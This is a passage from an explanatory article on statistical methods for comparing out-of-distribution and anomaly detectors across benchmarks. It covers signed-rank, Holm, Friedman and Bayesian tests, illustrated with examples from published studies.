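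On AUROC, the wins and losses are about the same size, so the rank sums are roughly equal and the test finds no significant difference. On AUPR-Out, the new detector's wins of about 0.20 all outrank its losses of about 0.04. The rank sums are 222 and 78, and the new detector is significantly better (p = 0.04). On AUPR-In, the baseline is significantly better, also with p = 0.04. Both detectors have an AUPR-In close to 1 where OOD examples are rare, so the new detector's wins are tiny and its losses on the balanced pairings get the high ranks.

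Running the test on AUROC avoids this problem, as does reweighting every pairing to the same base rate before computing AUPR, if the scores are available. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling is not enough, because the gains would still differ, at 0.08 on the balanced pairings and 0.20 on the others. A reader who has only the published AUPRs can compare pairings with similar base rates or use the sign test, although the sign test's result can also depend on the base rate when ROC curves cross.

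Even when base rates are equal, not all differences are comparable. Raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 both halve the share of wrongly ranked pairs, but the second gain is only a fifth as large, so the signed-rank test gives it a lower rank. The test therefore tends to give more weight to difficult pairings, where there is more room to improve.

### Training runs instead of datasets

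Some papers apply the test to repeated training runs instead of datasets. The p-value then concerns more networks trained in the same way, and two papers from 2026 show that it may reveal little about other data.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that many detectors are better at spotting an unfamiliar mark when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. In one experiment, they trained 25 networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, then tested a Mahalanobis-distance detector on images with ink marks. Each network gave one AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, and one for green ink, which does not.

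A signed-rank test on the 25 differences gave a p-value of 3.28 × 10⁻⁶. In the exact test, this corresponds to rank sums of 314 and 11, so the detector must have done better on red ink than on green with at least 21 of the 25 networks. The test compares one detector on two kinds of OOD data, not two detectors. It supports the claim that, with networks trained this way, the detector would usually do better on these red marks than on these green ones.

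That evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the networks are not independent. Anthony and colleagues trained them in five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, so any two networks share at least about three-quarters of their training images. Benavoli and colleagues note that no unbiased estimate of the resulting correlation exists. A common rule of thumb sets it to the share of data held out in each fold, here 1/5. Under that rule, the variance of the average is proportional to 1/25 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.29 instead of 1/25 = 0.04, so the standard error is 2.7 times as large. (The rule was designed for t-tests on accuracy, so it is only a rough guide here.)

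The test also doesn't account for the choice of images. The dataset has only 22 images with red ink alone and 22 with green ink alone, and all 25 networks were tested on the same ones. The share of ID images that a red-ink image outranks varies from one red-ink image to another. If its standard deviation is 0.28, which is plausible for an AUROC near 0.75, then using only 22 images gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.06, which training more networks would not reduce.

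The result also depends on which layer of the network the detector uses. Anthony and colleagues used the best-performing layer, and they show that with some other layers red ink is no easier to detect than purple or black. Their broader claim has better support from other experiments, in which they tested 40 detectors and changed only the colour of the charts that appear in some skin images.

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares four ways of training a classifier, with five runs of each on every ID dataset. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the results are equally variable. Welch's test suits this experiment better than the signed-rank test because each method's networks are trained separately, so the runs have no natural pairs. Welch's test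 can also give a significant result with five runs per method.

The table shows average AUROC on near-OOD data, in percent, for three of the methods. Cross-entropy is the usual training objective for classifiers. Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of each class above the others, and triplet loss trains it to place images of the same class close together.

| ID data | Cross-entropy | Average precision loss | Triplet loss |
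|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.23 | 88.80 | 88.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.94 | 79.32 | 76.95 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.54 | 82.47 | 74.44 |

The standard deviation between runs was less than half a point in every case, so even small differences can be significant. On CIFAR-10, average precision loss is better than cross-entropy, and Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.04. On the other two datasets, cross-entropy is better, with p-values below 0.0001. Each result concerns only one dataset. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 could have found average precision loss significantly better, and repeating the training a hundred times would not have revealed that the ranking reverses on CIFAR-100.

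Genç and colleagues call cross-entropy the most consistent choice in the setting they studied, but warn that the pattern may not hold for other network designs. They gave each training method its own scoring rule, so their results compare combinations of training method and scoring rule. They did not measure AUPR.

More runs can also make a negligible difference statistically significant. On a hepatitis dataset, Benavoli and colleagues got a p-value of 0.077 for the difference between naive Bayes and AODE with 15 cross-validation results, and 0.048 with all 100, although almost all the differences were below one percentage point. A researcher with several runs per pairing should average them before testing, because entering five runs on each of 22 pairings as 110 differences would treat retraining as new data.

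### What the choice of benchmarks leaves out

A test over pairings treats them as a random sample from some larger population, but researchers usually choose datasets because they are available and other papers use them. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) describe a typical case from time-series classification in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*. They used 108 of the 128 datasets in a public archive. They left out 15 because of missing values or unequal series lengths, one because a class had only one training example, and four because some classifiers had no published results. With 108 datasets, the signed-rank test can detect very small differences, but it provides little evidence about how classifiers compare on series with missing values.

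The choice of datasets also determines how much each kind of OOD input counts. In a third of the scenarios that Guérin and colleagues tested, the OOD images were modified to fool the network. This favors a detector that is unusually good at finding such images, even if nobody would attack the system it will run in. Testing each kind of OOD data separately would show whether the same detector is ahead on all of them.

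The intended claim also determines which results count as independent. A company that has already trained its classifier may only want to know which detector will work better with that network on new kinds of OOD input. It can then treat the network as fixed and the OOD datasets as the sample. Nine OOD datasets could be enough for a significant result, but not if six of them are altered copies of the same images. A claim that one detector is better for image classifiers in general also needs a varied sample of ID datasets and networks.

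## How are more than two detectors compared, and how large is a real difference?

The signed-rank test compares two detectors, but most benchmark papers include more. Six detectors, for example, form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, each test would have a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Without a correction, 15 independent tests would have a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of at least one false positive. The tests overlap because each detector takes part in five of them, which lowers the chance to about 37% for normally distributed scores on many pairings.

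### Holm's correction

The chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but can find more differences. For 15 tests it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
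3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and treat that result and all later ones as not significant.

The table gives the five smallest p-values from an invented comparison of six detectors on 12 pairings.

| Smaller rank sum | p | Holm threshold | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0033 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.0042 | 0.059 |
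| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.0045 | 0.059 |

All five would be significant without a correction. Three remain significant with Holm's correction, but only two with Bonferroni's, because the third p-value, 0.0034, is just above its threshold of 0.0033. Holm's adjusted p-values are the smallest p-value multiplied by 15, the next by 14 and so on, so readers can compare them directly with 0.05. An adjusted value cannot exceed 1 or fall below the one before it, which is why the last two are equal.

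The correction raises the number of pairings a benchmark needs. With nine pairings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0039, which is above the first threshold of 0.0033. Ten pairings can give 0.0020, but only if one detector beats another on all ten. Twenty detectors form 190 pairs and need at least 13 pairings. If the only planned comparisons are between a paper's own detector and five baselines, there are five tests, so the first threshold is 0.01 and eight pairings could be enough.

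### Mean ranks and critical-difference diagrams

The Friedman test checks for differences among all the detectors at once. It ranks them on each pairing, with 1 for the best, and averages each detector's ranks. For k detectors on N pairings, the test statistic measures how far these mean ranks spread around their overall average, (k + 1)/2:

Q = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × Σ (mean rank − (k + 1)/2)²

If the detectors are equally good, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This approximation tends to miss real differences, so *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022), a paper on interpretable models, uses a more accurate version based on the F distribution:

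F = (N − 1)Q / (N(k − 1) − Q)

A significant result shows that some detectors differ, but not which ones. Demšar proposed following it with the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods significantly different if their mean ranks differ by more than a critical difference. The critical difference is √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of methods.

A critical-difference diagram places each method on a line at its mean rank and draws a bar across methods that do not differ significantly. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) uses one to compare five algorithms on 20 datasets. The bars can overlap. In a diagram of time-series classifiers by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, one bar joins MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime and another joins H-InceptionTime to InceptionTime, but no bar joins MultiROCKET to InceptionTime.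 A bar therefore means only that the test found no significant difference between two methods, not that they are equally good.

### How other methods can change the verdict

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are compared. Their artificial example has five methods, here called V to Z, on 20 datasets.

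| Method | Accuracy on datasets 1–10 (%) | Accuracy on datasets 11–20 (%) | Ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50 | 80 | 5 and 3 | 4 |
| W | 80 | 50 | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| X | 55 | 45 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Y | 60 | 85 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 |
| Z | 65 | 90 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

V and W each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets, so a signed-rank test on the two gives a p-value of 1. But W's mean rank is better by 1.5, because V is four places behind when W wins, with the other three methods between them, while W is only one place behind when V wins. With a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons, the critical difference is 2.81 × √(30/120) = 1.40, so W is significantly better by the mean-ranks test.

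This could easily happen in a paper that tests weaker versions of its own detector. Suppose a new detector and an older one each win ten of 20 pairings, and the paper includes three weaker versions of the new detector. The new detector comes second in the ten pairings that the older one wins. In the other ten, the weaker versions may also beat the older detector, which then comes fifth. The mean ranks are then 1.5 for the new detector and 3 for the older one, again more than 1.40 apart.

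Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two methods, one better than the other on about 86% of datasets, alongside three far stronger ones. With 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between the two in 94% of simulations. The mean-ranks test detected it in fewer than 5% without a correction for multiple tests, and would almost never detect it with one. The three stronger methods almost always take the top three places, so the other two are rarely more than one rank apart.

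The problem also appears with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, in groups that each contained these two classifiers and two others. The difference between the two was significant in seven of the ten possible groups. The signed-rank test on the two classifiers gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of the group. They therefore recommend a signed-rank or sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of tests.

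Their remedy makes the p-value for a pair of methods independent of the other methods in the comparison, but whether the difference is significant after Holm's correction still depends on the others. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared two time-series classifiers, DrCIF and InceptionTime, as part of a larger group. The difference between the two was not significant when the group included the classifier ResNet, but became significant when STSF replaced ResNet, even though the accuracies of DrCIF and InceptionTime had not changed.

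Holm's threshold for a comparison depends on how many others have larger p-values. A new method that performs about as well as the rest adds large p-values and makes the thresholds stricter, but one that clearly loses to all the others adds tiny p-values, which leave the thresholds for the remaining comparisons unchanged. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a table of pairwise results that stay the same when methods are added or removed. Such a table cannot also control the family-wise error rate, so a paper might do better to report both unadjusted and adjusted p-values.

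### Size and consistency

A statistically significant difference can be small, even after correction for multiple tests. The median difference gives its size in the units of the score. In the eight-pairing example, the middle two differences are +1.2 and +2.3, so the new detector's median gain is 1.75 points of AUPR. If the pairings are independent, the range from the second-smallest difference to the second-largest, −0.4 to +4.1, is a 93% confidence interval for the true median.

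The rank-biserial correlation, r, measures how consistently the ranks favour one detector:

r = (positive rank sum − negative rank sum) / (sum of all ranks)

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total. For the eight pairings it is (31 − 5)/36, or 0.72. It is 1 if the new detector scores higher in every pairing, 0 if the rank sums are equal, and −1 if the new detector scores lower in every pairing.

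Unlike the p-value, r does not automatically become more extreme as the number of pairings grows. With eight pairings, an r of 0.72 is not significant. *Rethinking Log Odds* gives 81 as the critical value for the smaller rank sum with 24 pairings, so an r of 0.46 is then enough for significance at 0.05 before any correction.

However, r does not measure the size of the differences in points. A detector that wins every pairing by 0.01 points has an r of 1. The modified monitor of Guérin and colleagues also has an r of 1 if we leave out ties, because its recall never fell, although it rose by only 0.02 on average. A paper therefore needs to report the median difference as well as r.

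### A region of practical equivalence

In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, a range called the region of practical equivalence. Their Bayesian signed-rank test uses this region to estimate the probability that one classifier is practically better, that the other is, or that the two are equivalent.

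The test takes every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and checks whether their average is below −1, within the region, or above +1. In the eight-pairing example, with a region of ±1 point of AUPR, 67% of the pairs favour the new detector, 28% fall within the region and 5% favour the baseline. (These figures count each pair of separate differences twice, once in each order.)

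As in the version without a region, the test repeats this calculation with random weights on the differences. It also adds a small weight at zero to represent the initial assumption. The probability of each conclusion is the share of repetitions in which it has the largest total weight. The table gives results for classifiers tested on 54 datasets, alongside the p-value of the ordinary signed-rank test. J48 builds decision trees, and grafted J48 is a variant of it.

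| First and second classifier | p | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive Bayes, AODE | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

A p-value alone does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter or whether two classifiers are equivalent. The first two comparisons are both highly significant, but only AODE's advantage over naive Bayes is likely to matter in practice. The last two are both far from significant. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are probably equivalent, while naive Bayes and J48 are almost certainly not, though the data do not show which is better.

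The initial assumption has little influence with 54 datasets. When Benavoli and colleagues moved the extra weight from zero to either extreme, the probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904. The assumption would matter more with eight pairings.

A region width chosen for accuracy is not suitable for AUPR. The same improvement in a ROC curve raises AUPR by an amount that depends on the base rate, so with a region of ±1 point, two detectors could count as equivalent on one benchmark and very different on another.

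### Language models on 24 configurations

Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, report both adjusted p-values and r. They passed stretches of sensor and server data through language models trained on text, then scored the models' internal features with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for points it can separate from the rest with few random splits. Six window lengths and four datasets gave 24 differences in AUROC for each pair of models.

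With interpolation used to convert the measurements into model inputs, Qwen had a significantly higher AUROC than the other trained language models except Mistral. The adjusted p-value for Qwen and Mistral was 1.00, which does not show that they perform equally well. The difference between them seems to depend on the dataset. Averaged over the window lengths, Qwen's AUROC is 11 points higher than Mistral's on the server data and half a point higher on one water-treatment dataset, but one to two points lower on the other two datasets. A user with data like the server measurements would have good reason to prefer Qwen.

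All 24 differences come from four datasets, so the significant p-values probably overstate the evidence about new data. Holm's correction covers only the tests within one input method, but Hermary and colleagues ran the full set for each of three methods.

Fewer differences between the trained models were significant with zero-padding, another input method. Hermary and colleagues treat this as further evidence that language models are hard to adapt to time series. But a very small change in the scores can move a p-value from just below 0.05 to just above it. They could have tested whether the input method matters by calculating how much the gap between two models changed in each of the 24 configurations and running a signed-rank test on those changes.

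### Top groups of OOD detectors

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compare about 20 scoring methods, many of them in several versions. Instead of AUROC or AUPR, they use two areas, AURC and AUGRC, that measure how many errors remain among the accepted inputs as the system accepts more of them. Their statistical procedure has four steps:

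1. Rank the methods within each block, which is one combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and measure.
2. Run the Friedman test, using the F distribution.
3. If it is significant, compare every pair of mean ranks with Conover's test and apply Holm's correction.
4. Link the methods that do not differ significantly, and list the largest groups in which every method is linked to every other.

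The detectors were ranked separately for each kind of test. On a convolutional network, methods based on class probabilities, including MSP, were in the top group for detecting the classifier's mistakes. Methods based on distances and directions in the network's internal features did better on OOD data that differed more from the training data.

Reporting a top group of methods avoids naming a single winner when the evidence does not support one. But Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's formula for comparing two methods divides the difference in their mean ranks by √(k(k + 1)/(6N)), as does the test that Benavoli and colleagues criticise. Whether a method belongs to the top group can therefore depend on which other methods are compared, and including several versions of one method can distort the ranks, just as including weaker versions of a new detector can.

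AURC and AUGRC also count as separate blocks, although both are computed from the same scores. If they rank the methods almost identically, including both metrics doubles N without adding data and makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge that the groups do not show the size of any difference, and that another follow-up test could group the methods differently. Group size can also depend on the number of OOD datasets, because more datasets make differences easier to detect. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the nearest category has two OOD datasets and the middle one has four, so the top group could shrink from the nearest category to the middle one even if the methods were just as close in performance. It is therefore hard to tell whether smaller groups mean that fewer methods cope with difficult OOD data, as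 Claros Olivares and Brockmeier infer.
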